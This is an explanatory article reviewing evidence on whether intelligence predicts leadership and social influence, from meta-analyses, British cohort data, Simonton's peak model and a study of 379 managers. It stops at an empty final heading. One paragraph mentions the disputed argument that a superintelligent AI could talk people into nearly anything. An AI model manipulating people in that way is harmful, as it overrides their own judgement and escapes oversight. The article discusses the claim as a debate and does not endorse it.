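# Whether general cognitive ability predicts influence over other people

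## What is being measured, and why the answer matters

General cognitive ability, or *g*, is what performance on very different mental tests has in common. People with more of it tend to do better at school and at work. Psychologists have long asked whether they also have more social influence, that is, whether they do more to change what other people believe, decide or do. Persuasion is social influence through communication. The best-known estimate concerns leadership. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) puts its correlation with intelligence at .27 after statistical corrections. How large that is, and whether it carries over to other kinds of influence, depends on what researchers measured and whom they studied.

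### General cognitive ability and IQ

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Researchers have kept finding this pattern since. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. Test scores correlated positively in every study, and a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores, sometimes more. The remaining differences come from narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, from skills specific to a single test, and from error, such as the effect of having a good day.

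To estimate *g*, researchers ideally give a large group a varied battery of tests and compute the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. A simpler way is to use the total from one test with varied questions, or a single test that tracks *g* closely. IQ scores are estimates of this kind, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the unit of spread, is 15 points. Deary and colleagues note that two different batteries, given to the same large sample, yield *g* estimates that correlate highly, so the choice of battery matters less than one might expect. People's rankings are also fairly stable over time, with scores at age 11 correlating at .6 to .7 with scores at about 80.

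Nobody knows why people's test scores rise and fall together. The usual view is that *g* is a real property of people that causes this pattern. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts this with the view that *g* is a consequence of the scores and only summarizes them. An IQ score can predict who becomes a leader whichever view is correct.

A more important limitation here is that the IQ scale ranks people against each other and has no zero point. Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. A score of 130 only places a person in the top 2% of the population. A rise from 100 to 103 also need not be the same improvement as a rise from 133 to 136.

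IQ tests also leave out many skills that seem relevant to influence, such as calming an angry colleague or holding the attention of a room. Personality is largely separate from intelligence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* reviews the links between intelligence and the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, and reports consistent ones for only two: correlations of .25 to .33 with openness to experience, and of -.10 to -.15 with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. It reports no consistent link with extraversion, the tendency to be sociable and assertive. Deary and colleagues, who consider *g* a good predictor, still warn that it "is far from being all that matters".

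### Six outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Influence" covers several outcomes, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the next.

| Outcome | Usual measure | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking intelligent | Ratings by acquaintances or teammates | Confidence, talking a lot |
| Becoming the leader (leadership emergence) | Votes or nominations in a group | Dominance, popularity |
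| Leading well (leadership effectiveness) | Ratings of the leader, or the group's results | A good team, luck |
| Holding high office | Public or company records | Ambition, family background |
| Winning a negotiation | Money or points at the end | A strong bargaining position |
| Changing a mind | Opinions before and after a message | The topic, the listener's earlier views |

People are poor judges of each other's intelligence. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a correlation of .29 between acquaintances' ratings and measured intelligence, and people are only slightly better at rating themselves (.32). Much of what makes a person look clever must therefore be something other than the abilities the test measures.

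Speaking up may be one way people gain influence. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, studied how assertive people come to seem competent. *Survival of the loudest*, a news report on the work from Management Issues, describes two tests. In one, both teammates and outside judges rated the most outspoken members higher in general intelligence. In the other, groups rated the people who spoke up most as the best leaders and the best at mathematics, even when their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, did not support this. The most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the least dominant quarter.

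*Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, a study of 347 business students, proposed that people's traits affect their reputation for intellect, which in turn affects whether they become leaders, and its model fitted the data well. If so, a researcher who measures intelligence by asking group members who is clever is partly measuring the reputation that made someone a leader. The correlation between these ratings and leadership will be large but provide little evidence about *g*.

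Someone can also become a leader without leading well, since groups sometimes choose badly. People can also be influential without being liked. Cheng et al. (2013) had strangers work on a group task and then judge one another. Members gained influence, according to both observers and a behavioural measure, whether they relied on dominance (getting their way by intimidation) or prestige (earning respect for what they know), but the group liked only those who relied on prestige.

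High office is also different, because it brings the power to decide without persuading anybody, while an adviser may change a president's mind without holding office. Negotiation has two forms that call for different skills. In distributive bargaining the parties divide a fixed amount, and in integrative bargaining they look for trades that leave both sides better off. The table leaves out emotion recognition ability, which is accuracy in telling what others feel from face, voice or body, because it is a skill that might help with any of these outcomes and is not influence itself.

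### How large a correlation of .27 is

A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from -1 to 1. Each person's two scores are expressed as distances from the average in SDs and multiplied together, and *r* is the mean of these products. For example, a person with an IQ of 115, one SD above average, who is half an SD above average as a leader contributes 1 × 0.5. When people above average on one measure are mostly above average on the other, the products are mostly positive and so is *r*. A correlation can miss a curved relationship, such as one that rises to a peak and then falls. It also cannot show that intelligence causes the outcome, because something else, such as having educated parents, might raise both.

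The standard way to interpret a correlation of *r* = .27 between intelligence and leadership is to square it. This gives .073, so intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variance in leadership, which sounds negligible. A probability is easier to grasp, because variance is the square of the SD and few people think in squared units.

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, supplied one. Pick two people at random. If both measures follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, jointly as well as singly, the more intelligent of the two also scores higher on the outcome with probability

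1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

For *r* = .27, the arcsine is .273 radians. Dividing by π gives .087, and adding .5 gives a probability of about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The formula comes from geometry. We can write the two people's difference on the outcome as *r* times their difference in intelligence, plus independent noise multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). If we plot the intelligence difference on one axis and the noise on the other, both in SDs, the cloud of possible pairs is perfectly round, so the probability of any wedge drawn from the centre is its share of the full circle's angle. Person A is more intelligent than person B in half the circle, an angle of π. Within that half, A also comes out ahead on the outcome in a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing the wedge's angle by π gives the formula.

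Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, apply the same reasoning to Karl Pearson's data from 1896, in which the heights of fathers and sons correlate at .40. A father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son who is also taller than average. That is only four percentage points above the figure for intelligence and leadership, even though people generally think of height as running in families. In the teaching note *CL*, Wuensch (2015) lists 53% for a correlation of .10, 67% for .50 and 86% for .90.

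The correlation looks more important at the extremes. With *r* = .27, a person with an IQ of 130 has an expected outcome about half an SD above average. That person has a 6.5% chance of landing more than two SDs above average, in roughly the top 2% of everyone, compared with 1.9% for a person with an IQ of 100. The person with the higher IQ is therefore more than three times as likely to reach the top group, but will still very probably miss it. The same correlation can be called trivial because it explains 7% of the variance, or important because of this threefold difference. Both figures are correct, provided that the relationship stays linear up to the highest scores.

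### Corrections for unreliability and range restriction

Correlations in real data are usually too low, partly because measurement is unreliable, and psychologists often adjust them upward. For example, two people rating the same leader disagree, and that noise weakens any correlation with the ratings. To correct for this, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that describes how consistent they are. An observed correlation of .20 with ratings of reliability .60 becomes .26. The same correction can be made for noise in the intelligence test.

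The other reason is range restriction, which means that the sample covers only part of the population's spread. Suppose a company hires mostly high scorers, so the IQ spread is 15 points among applicants but only 10 among staff. Among staff, intelligence correlates with performance at *r* = .20. The usual formula multiplies *r* by *u*, the applicants' spread divided by the staff's (here 1.5), and then divides by √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)). This gives an estimate of .29 for all applicants. But if the spread among staff was really 14 points, the correct estimate is .21, and almost all of the increase from .20 to .29 was an error.

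According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, personnel psychologists made that mistake for decades by applying a large correction for range restriction to every study. The correction factors came mostly from studies that tested applicants and later measured the performance of those hired, where the narrowing can be severe. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test, so the narrowing was usually small. Without the large correction, the estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance falls from .51 to .31, and newer data lower it to .23. Some personnel psychologists reject the lower figures and hold that restriction does need correcting. *Obtaining Unbiased Results in Meta-Analysis* also argues that ignoring such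 distortions can lead to wrong conclusions about the average effect.

It therefore matters which corrections a figure includes. Judge and colleagues give .21 for leadership before adjusting for range restriction and .27 after. The higher number is an estimate for a population with the full spread of intelligence, and no one observed it directly in the samples.

### Selection bias

Range restriction typically shrinks a correlation, but selection bias can create one that does not exist in the population or reverse one that does. Selection bias arises when the traits under study affect who enters the sample.

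A hypothetical firm has 100 applicants. Half are intelligent, half are charming, and the two traits are unrelated. The firm hires anyone with at least one of them. In this example, intelligence adds one point to a person's influence over colleagues and charm adds two.

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and charming | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Intelligent only | 25 | 25 | 1 |
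| Charming only | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Among all the applicants, the intelligent ones average 2 points of influence and the others average 1. A researcher who studies only the employees finds that both groups average 2, because everyone hired without intelligence has charm. The researcher concludes that intelligence has no effect on influence, even though the example assumes that it does. The staff would also seem to confirm the stereotype that intelligent people are less charming. Half of the intelligent employees are charming, compared with all of the others, so the two traits have a correlation of -.5 among employees despite being unrelated among applicants. If charm were worth three points, the intelligent employees would average less influence than their colleagues.

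Epidemiologists call this collider bias because two causes "collide" in a shared effect, here getting into the sample. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that selects on academic and sporting ability, which are almost unrelated in the population but strongly related among the pupils. In intelligence research, some studies have found that brighter people are less conscientious. One explanation is that they have less need to compensate with hard work. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* describes a rival explanation, that the true relation is zero or positive but sometimes looks negative in selected samples.

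Managers, chief executives and members of parliament have all been selected in this way, usually more than once. The range restriction formula does not correct the resulting bias, because it assumes that people were selected on the measured trait, when they were also selected on charm, which nobody measured. A better remedy is to test people before anyone has selected them.

### Why the question is disputed

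Much of the current interest in this question comes from arguments about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect a machine with superhuman intelligence to have superhuman influence too, and to be able to talk people into nearly anything. Critics answer that brilliant people do not rule everyone else. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* similarly observes that scientists and other experts often find workable solutions to the world's problems but cannot carry them out, because that power belongs to presidents, prime ministers and dictators. The two sides disagree about how strongly intelligence and influence are related among humans, and about whether a relation found among humans would hold for anything far outside the human range.

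## Intelligence and leadership across 151 samples

Psychologists have changed their minds twice about the link between intelligence and leadership. Reviews by Ralph Stogdill in 1948 and Richard Mann in 1959 left many researchers believing that no trait reliably sets leaders apart. In 1986 Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger pooled the evidence statistically and found a corrected correlation of about .50 for intelligence. In 2004 Judge and colleagues found .21, or .27 after also correcting for range restriction. The more intelligent of two people picked at random would have a 67% chance of also scoring higher on leadership if the correlation is .50, and a 57% chance if it is .21.

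### Pooling the studies

Timothy Judge searched for all studies published since the Second World War that reported a correlation between a measure of intelligence and leadership, according to a University of Florida news release, *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004). He found 96 sources containing 151 independent samples, meaning that no two samples share members.

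In a meta-analysis, researchers pool the results of many studies, usually giving larger samples more weight. Suppose a study of 50 cadets finds a correlation of .40 and a study of 450 managers finds .10. The simple average is .25, but the weighted average is .13. Researchers then correct the weighted average for unreliable measurement.

Using only published studies may overstate the average relationship between intelligence and leadership, because journals are more likely to accept a study that finds a clear relationship than one that finds none.

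The 2004 figure covers both leadership emergence and leadership effectiveness, whereas Lord and colleagues looked only at emergence. Judge and colleagues' results suggest that adding studies of effectiveness was not the main reason the estimate fell. Intelligence correlated about equally with objective measures of leadership, such as a group's results, and with people's perceptions of it, so the perception studies must also have averaged far below .50. Some of those perceptions were ratings of leaders already in post, so the link with emergence could be somewhat stronger. The main reason for the drop is probably that Lord and colleagues had fewer and older studies.

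*Great man or great myth?* (Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues, 2011) gives a second estimate for effectiveness alone. It pooled studies of 25 traits and skills, corrected only for unreliable measurement, and found a result for intelligence similar to that of Judge and colleagues. Intelligence had a consistently positive correlation with effectiveness but is not among the 13 characteristics listed as having consistently positive correlations above .20, so its correlation must have been .20 or lower. The correlation was about the same for junior and senior leaders, but higher in business than in government and the military.

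### Tested and perceived intelligence

Nearly 95% of the intelligence measures in the 2004 meta-analysis were written tests. The others were ratings of how intelligent a leader seemed. These correlated more strongly with leadership than the tests did, but there were too few of them to affect the overall figure much. Even if the correlations for ratings had averaged .60 and made up 5% of the evidence, those for tests would still have averaged .19.

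One explanation for the difference is that people credit leaders with intelligence because they lead. According to implicit leadership theory, which Judge and colleagues think their results support, everyone has a mental picture of a typical leader that includes intelligence. A person who fits the picture is more likely to become a leader, and once someone is in charge, others assume that person has the other traits in the picture. A manager whose project succeeds may then seem brilliant to the team, whatever the manager's test scores.

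A second explanation is that the same person often gives both ratings. An employee who likes the boss may rate the boss as both clever and a good leader, and the two ratings will correlate even if neither is accurate. Hoffman and colleagues warn of this problem for some of their own largest correlations, including .52 for decision making and .40 for management skills, because a leader's co-workers commonly rate both the skill and the leader's effectiveness.

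The raters may also be noticing something real. A colleague who has watched a manager handle a crisis may have seen practical judgement that no written test covers. We can't tell from a correlation between two ratings how much of it comes from each source.

Reputation could explain much of the correlation between tested intelligence and becoming a leader. Acquaintances' ratings of intelligence correlate .29 with test scores (see the previous section). Suppose that these ratings correlate .60 with becoming a leader, and that intelligence helps only by improving a person's reputation. Tested intelligence would then correlate .29 × .60 = .17 with becoming a leader, which is not far below .21.

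However, tested intelligence also goes with better group results, which reputation does not easily explain. Hoffman and colleagues found that cognitive ability correlated more strongly with objective measures of effectiveness than with ratings. Charisma, dominance and self-confidence showed the opposite pattern, as did the average correlation across all 25 characteristics (.29 with ratings and .21 with objective measures). This suggests that raters partly overlook what intelligent leaders contribute and give charismatic leaders more credit than their results justify. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because companies may give their brightest managers the best teams. Experiments covered in a later section avoid this problem by assigning managers to teams at random.

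### Comparison with personality

Judge had earlier led a similar meta-analysis of personality, *Personality and leadership* (2002). Extraversion correlated .31 with leadership, more than any other trait in the five-factor model. The best weighted sum of all five traits correlated .48 with leadership (the multiple correlation). In the university's news release, Judge concluded that personality matters more than intelligence and that the best leaders have a compelling vision and can motivate others.

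Extraversion does predict leadership better than intelligence does, but the difference is small. With a correlation of .31, the more extraverted of two people has a 60% chance of also scoring higher on leadership, compared with 57% for the more intelligent of two people. The figure of .48 combines five predictors, so it is not fair to compare it with the figure for intelligence alone.

The difference almost disappears for leadership effectiveness. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011), in *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership*, collected the corrected correlations from both meta-analyses:

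| Trait | Correlation with leadership effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .24 |
| Openness to experience | .24 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | .22 |
| Agreeableness | .21 |
| Intelligence | .21 |
| Conscientiousness | .16 |

Extraversion's correlation with leadership in general is .31, but its correlation with effectiveness is .24, so it seems to help people become leaders more than it helps them lead effectively. The 2004 figure for intelligence is for leadership in general, and the estimate by Hoffman and colleagues suggests it would be about the same or slightly lower for effectiveness alone.

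These correlations also overlap. Open people tend to be more intelligent, so some of the .24 for openness may be due to intelligence, or some of the correlation for intelligence may be due to openness. DeRue and colleagues point out that the earlier meta-analyses had each looked at one kind of trait without controlling for the others. In their own analysis, leaders' traits and behaviours (such as organizing the work or inspiring people) together explained at least 31% of the variance in each of four measures of effectiveness. Behaviour tended to explain more than traits did, and DeRue and colleagues suggest that traits affect results partly by changing how leaders behave.

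### When a leader's intelligence helps

The psychologist Fred Fiedler developed cognitive resource theory in the 1980s to explain when a leader's intelligence helps a group. Intelligent leaders tend to make better plans, but a plan is useful only if the group carries it out. The theory therefore predicts that intelligence helps most when leaders are directive (telling people what to do). If a leader lets the group decide, the quality of the decision depends more on the members' abilities.

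Stress interferes at an earlier stage. A leader who is worried about a hostile boss has less attention left for the problem and falls back on habit. Experience should then help more than intelligence, because an experienced leader has better habits.

Judge and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing the correlations found under different conditions. Stress and directiveness each affected the correlation, and the researchers took this as support for the theory. If they were right, the correlation varies a good deal around the average of .21. For example, a correlation of .35 in calm settings and .07 in stressful ones would also average .21, and a company choosing a manager for a calm department would then be wrong to rely on the average.

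Nobody assigned leaders to stressful or calm conditions at random, which weakens the comparison. Stressful jobs may also be more dangerous, have stricter rules or attract different people, and any of these could change the correlation.

Under the theory, a directive leader can turn a good plan into action because the group already accepts the leader's orders. The theory includes no claim that intelligence helps anyone win that acceptance, so it doesn't support the idea that intelligence gives people power over others.

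### Children who later became managers

To find out whether intelligence comes before leadership, it helps to measure it long before anyone leads. Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015), in *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy*, did this with about 17,000 working people from two representative British cohorts, one born in 1958 and the other in 1970. The participants had taken tests of verbal skill and reasoning at the age of 10 or 11. From their twenties onward, researchers asked them about once a decade whether they managed other people at work and, if so, whether they supervised more or fewer than 25, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Can Leadership Potential be Predicted at Age 10?*

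On average, each additional standard deviation (SD) of childhood ability was associated with a 6.2 percentage point higher probability of holding a leadership role. In the 1970 cohort, 37.3% of children one SD above average later held such roles, compared with 25.4% of those one SD below; in the 1958 cohort, it was 27.8% compared with 15.1%. These percentages are adjusted for other differences between the children. More able children also went on to supervise more people.

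We can compare these percentages with the meta-analysis by converting them into correlations. The conversion assumes that everyone has an underlying tendency to become a manager, that this tendency is normally distributed, and that people above a certain threshold get the job. The gap in the 1970 cohort then implies a correlation of about .17 between this tendency and childhood ability, and the gap in the 1958 cohort implies about .22. The two meta-analytic estimates of .21 and .27 come from quite different evidence, mostly ratings and group results, but the lower one fits the cohorts well.

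The halo effect cannot explain this result, because a promotion at 40 cannot raise someone's score on a written test taken at 10. The cohorts also avoid much of the selection bias of studying only managers, because they include people who never led anybody. Some bias remains because the analysis covers only people in work. Family background may also affect both test scores and careers in ways that the statistical adjustment misses.

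Education explains part of the link. More able children tended to stay in education longer, and people with more education were more likely to become managers. Employers may value what graduates have learned, or they may require a degree for management jobs. In the second case, intelligence helps people become managers by helping them get a degree, and they need no unusual influence over colleagues.

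Holding a supervisory job is also a rather low standard for leadership. A shift supervisor with three staff counts as a leader in these data, but a union organizer or an admired scientist with no staff does not. The data also don't show who managed well.

Other characteristics, such as sex, can matter more than large differences in ability. By age 50, about 50% of the men and 30% of the women were managers, and at every level of ability women were less likely than men to be managers. That gap of 20 percentage points is larger than the gap of 12 or 13 between people whose childhood scores differed by two SDs, or 30 IQ points.

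### How much the range restriction dispute matters

The remaining question about the 2004 estimate is whether to use .21 or .27. By the usual formula, .27 is right if the standard deviation of IQ in the samples was about 11.5 points, compared with 15 in the population. Researchers rarely know the standard deviation in every sample, so they often take the studies that report it, calculate the average ratio of sample to population standard deviation using published test norms for the population, and apply that ratio to all the samples. Judge and colleagues used broadly this method.

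As the previous section explained, this practice inflated estimates in research on hiring. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a European meta-analysis of 120 studies on cognitive ability and job performance. An estimate of range restriction was available for only 20 of the studies, and the meta-analysis applied the average to all of them. Together with a correction for unreliable ratings, this raised the correlation from .29 to .62. But about 78% of the studies had tested current employees, whom employers had mostly selected by other means.

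Selecting people on something other than an intelligence test narrows the range of their test scores only a little. If a company hires the 30% of applicants who do best in an interview, and interview scores correlate .50 with an intelligence test, the spread of test scores among the people hired is still 90% of the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues could not find two different kinds of selection method that correlated much more than .50, so they think the narrowing is usually small. When the information needed for a correction is missing, they recommend making none and accepting a slight underestimate.

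Their critics cite older data in which the spread of cognitive test scores among staff was closer to 70% of the spread among applicants, and argue that missing information about range restriction does not mean there was none. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied to one group of critics in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, saying that they support correction when researchers have the applicants' scores, and that settings with severe restriction are uncommon. The dispute has continued, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions.

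Employers want to know how well a test works among applicants, but the question here is who leads among people in general. Managers and students probably vary less in intelligence than the whole population does, even if managers vary almost as much as the people who applied for their jobs, so some correction is reasonable. The table shows how the 2004 estimate changes under different assumptions, starting from .21.

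| IQ spread (SD) in the samples | Corrected correlation | Chance that the more intelligent of two people scores higher on leadership |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points (no restriction) | .21 | 57% |
| 13.5 points (90% of the population's) | .23 | 57% |
| 11.5 points (implied by the .27 estimate) | .27 | 59% |
| 10.5 points (70% of the population's) | .29 | 59% |

The dispute has greatly changed estimates of how well intelligence predicts job performance, but it changes the odds here by only about two percentage points. A corrected correlation between .2 and .3 seems a safe estimate for people within the ordinary range of intelligence. It is less clear whether this holds for the most intelligent people, because leaders' ratings may peak at some IQ and decline above it (see the next section).

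The dispute does change how the leadership figure compares with the figure for job performance. In 2004, before the downward revisions described in the previous section, Judge could say that intelligence predicted leadership much less well than it predicted job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the correlation with job performance at .22 in studies from this century, almost the same as the .21 for leadership. Leadership is no longer unusual, because intelligence now seems to be a fairly weak predictor of performance in most jobs.

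The leadership samples, however, all date from 2004 or earlier, and the estimate might also fall if someone repeated the analysis with newer ones. *A Bibliometric Review of Research on Intelligence in Leadership Studies*, which covers publications from 1991 to 2022, finds that researchers who study intelligence and leadership now focus mainly on emotional intelligence.

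## Whether very high IQ lowers a leader's standing

The correlation of .2 to .3 between intelligence and leadership describes a straight line, on which each extra IQ point helps a leader equally. Some psychologists think the relation is curvilinear, so that a leader's standing rises with IQ up to a peak and then falls, because people stop following someone whose reasoning is too far beyond them. In the best-known test of this idea, managers with IQs of about 120 got the best ratings.

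### Hollingworth's gifted children

The idea goes back at least to Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist who studied gifted children in New York schools. She wrote in *Gifted Children* (1926) that the leader of a group of children with an average IQ of 100 is likely to have an IQ between 115 and 130. A child's chances of leading such a group fall above 130 and are very small above 160. But a child with an IQ of 160 may well lead a group whose average is 130.

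Hollingworth's main example is J., a nine-year-old boy with an IQ of 190. In an ordinary fifth grade, he had never led anything and took almost no part in the other children's play. He used words like "reciprocal" and "capitulate", which the others didn't understand, and had no interest in tag. The school then moved him to a special class with an average IQ of 164. Before the school year ended, his new classmates had elected him editor of the class paper and then classroom monitor, and in the second year they made him captain in contests against other classes.

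J.'s age may also have mattered, so this may not be a natural experiment in which only the group changed. A nine-year-old in the fifth grade is younger and smaller than most classmates, and Hollingworth thought that size helps children lead. The special classes took children of about nine to eleven. Hollingworth's IQs also come from dividing mental age by actual age, which produces more extreme scores than the modern scale.

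Other investigators of the time had found leaders among children with IQs above 140 as well as among those between 120 and 140. Hollingworth replied that these children probably went to schools where the average IQ was well above 100. That may be right, but Hollingworth offered observations rather than counts, and later changed the favourable range. *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (Hollingworth, 1942) puts the best IQ for winning other children's confidence, and for personal happiness, somewhere between 125 and 155.

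### How Simonton derived a peak

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modeled the idea mathematically in *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups*. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the reasoning. People accept a leader who can solve problems better than they can, so a candidate's influence depends on how many group members are less intelligent than the candidate. In a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a person with an IQ of 100 surpasses 50% of the members, a person with 115 surpasses 84%, and a person with 130 surpasses 98%. The first 15 IQ points above the average add 34 percentage points, and the next 15 add only 14. If nothing else mattered, more intelligence would always increase a candidate's influence, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

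Simonton then adds the assumption that people can understand a leader at most one SD above them. A leader with an IQ of 130 therefore loses everyone below 115 and keeps only the 14% of the group between 115 and 130. The share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader but can still understand them is largest, at 38%, when the leader is half an SD above the average.

The last ingredient is rivalry. Members who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault with the leader's proposals and look more competent. Simonton subtracts their share of the group from the share that can follow. Let *z* be the leader's distance above the group's average in SDs, and let Φ(*z*) be the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. Influence is then

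[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

At the peak the slope of this expression is zero. The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, so the peak is where twice the curve's height at *z* equals its height at *z* − 1. Solving for *z* gives 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2. For a group averaging 100 with an SD of 15, the results are:

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent members who can follow | Members more intelligent than the leader | Difference in percentage points |
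|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 118 (peak) | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

Simonton used an SD of 16 and so put the peak at 119.

If the group's average IQ is 110 instead, the peak moves up to 128, or 129 with Simonton's SD. An IQ of 130, which was too high for the previous group, is almost ideal for this one. In this group, 28% can follow a leader with that IQ and 9% have a higher IQ, a difference of 19 percentage points instead of 11.

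The peak doesn't depend much on the assumption that people can't follow someone more than one SD above them. If they could follow someone two SDs above them, the best IQ for a group averaging 100 would rise only from 118 to 120, though influence would decline more gently past the peak, with a leader at 130 keeping 80% of the peak influence instead of 59%. The weight given to rivals matters more. The peak moves from about 108, half an SD above the average, without rivals to 124 if rivals count double. Antonakis and colleagues connect this to the leader's job, placing the best IQ closer to the group's average when a leader mostly looks after relationships and further from it when the leader mostly organizes tasks.

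Even in this model, a leader who is too intelligent does better than an average one. A leader with an IQ of 145 does about as well as one with an IQ of 105, and much better than one with an IQ of 100, whom half the group can outperform.

The model also assumes that leaders cannot simplify what they say. If they could, the whole group would understand them and more intelligence would always help. Simonton argues that simplifying looks condescending to less intelligent followers and unsophisticated to everyone else. This assumption is the model's weakest, because good teachers explain hard things simply without losing their pupils' respect.

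### The study of managers

Antonakis and colleagues recruited 379 middle managers with an average age of 38, about a quarter of them women. Most worked for seven multinational companies in fields such as insurance, food and banking, and 28 came from executive courses. They lived in 30 countries, with the largest group in Switzerland.

The companies' personnel offices chose the raters, so managers could not pick their friends. The offices were asked to name about 12 people for each manager, mostly subordinates but also some peers and the manager's boss. 2,905 people replied anonymously, an average of 7.7 per manager.

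The raters described how often the manager behaved in certain ways. Ten scales covered behaviour that people associate with good leaders. Five of these measured transformational leadership, which includes inspiring people and paying attention to them as individuals. Four measured instrumental leadership, which means using expertise to set strategy and help people reach their goals, and one measured rewarding people for what they achieve. The other three scales covered behaviour that people associate with bad leaders: watching for mistakes, stepping in only once something has gone wrong, and avoiding leadership.

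The intelligence test was the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which takes 12 minutes. Only 171 managers, from four companies, took it, because the researchers could not always fit it in. Their average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111.

To look for a peak, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

rating = *a* + *b* × IQ + *c* × IQ² + other factors.

The relation is a straight line if *c* is zero and an upside-down U, with its peak at −*b*/(2*c*), if *c* is negative. The other factors were age, sex, the five broad personality traits, and the manager's company, country and year of assessment. The researchers corrected for measurement error but not for range restriction.

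The squared term was negative and statistically significant for eight of the ten good scales, although one of the eight met only a lenient threshold. Ratings on these eight scales peaked at IQs between 117 and 122, with an average of 120. At an IQ of 106, ratings rose by .55 SD for each SD increase in test scores. At 128, they fell by .61 SD for each SD increase. This decline was significant across the eight scales combined, but only three scales showed a significant decline individually at the usual 5% level. A linear term for intelligence added only half a percentage point to the variance explained by the other personal traits, and the squared term added another 3.4 points.

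The researchers had also predicted that managers far from the best IQ would get higher scores for bad leadership, but the data did not show this. Fradera (2017) concludes in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, an article for the British Psychological Society, that very bright managers were struggling to use good methods rather than falling into bad ones. If colleagues had simply disliked these managers, they would probably have rated them worse for bad leadership too.

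### How much evidence there is for a decline

Few of the managers were above the peak. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 40 of the 171 had IQs above 120 and about 10 had IQs above 128. The slope at 128 is therefore mostly an extrapolation from managers with lower IQs.

A squared term is also poor evidence of a decline, because a parabola has to come down after its peak. Suppose average ratings rise and then level off, at 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for IQs of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The best-fitting parabola still peaks at an IQ of 122 and then falls, from 3.12 at the peak to 2.97 at 130. The 2017 result could come from a plateau in the same way. A stricter test would be to fit one straight line to the managers below the peak and another to those above it, and check whether the second line slopes down. With about 40 managers above the peak, that test would detect only a large effect.

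The published figures also don't quite agree. The slope of a parabola changes at a constant rate, and the average slope goes from .33 at an IQ of 111 to −.37 at 124, so it should reach zero at about 117, not 120. If the peak is at 120, the slope at 128 should be about −.35, which is little more than half the published figure and harder to distinguish from zero.

Even if the parabola is right, the penalty is small for most bright managers. Because the curve is symmetrical and peaks at 120, a manager with an IQ of 130 should be rated about the same as one with 110, roughly an eighth of an SD below the peak. The penalty becomes serious only at about 140, where the predicted rating matches that of a manager with an IQ of 100, but hardly any of the managers scored that high.

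However, the result is not just noise from a complicated model. The researchers predicted each manager's ratings from an equation fitted to all the other managers, and the average error was 11% larger when they left intelligence out. Removing the one possible outlier made the curve slightly stronger. These checks show that the relation probably bends, but they don't show that it turns downward.

Selection bias is another possible explanation, since all these people were already managers. Companies might have promoted anyone with an IQ above 120 but others only for their charm, similar to how the hypothetical firm in the first section hired. The brightest managers would then get worse ratings even if intelligence did no harm.

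Other promotion rules have the opposite effect. Suppose charm and intelligence are unrelated, and a company promotes everyone whose scores on the two, measured in standard deviations (SDs) from the mean, add up to more than 1. Managers with an IQ of 100 will then average 1.5 SDs above the mean in charm, those with 115 will average 0.8, and those with 130 will average 0.3. Charm drops most steeply at the lower IQs, so the bias would hide an early rise in the ratings rather than create a late fall. The researchers found a steep early rise, and they adjusted for extraversion and agreeableness, which should remove part of any difference in charm. Selection could explain the decline only if companies promoted people in a particular way.

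### Ratings and results

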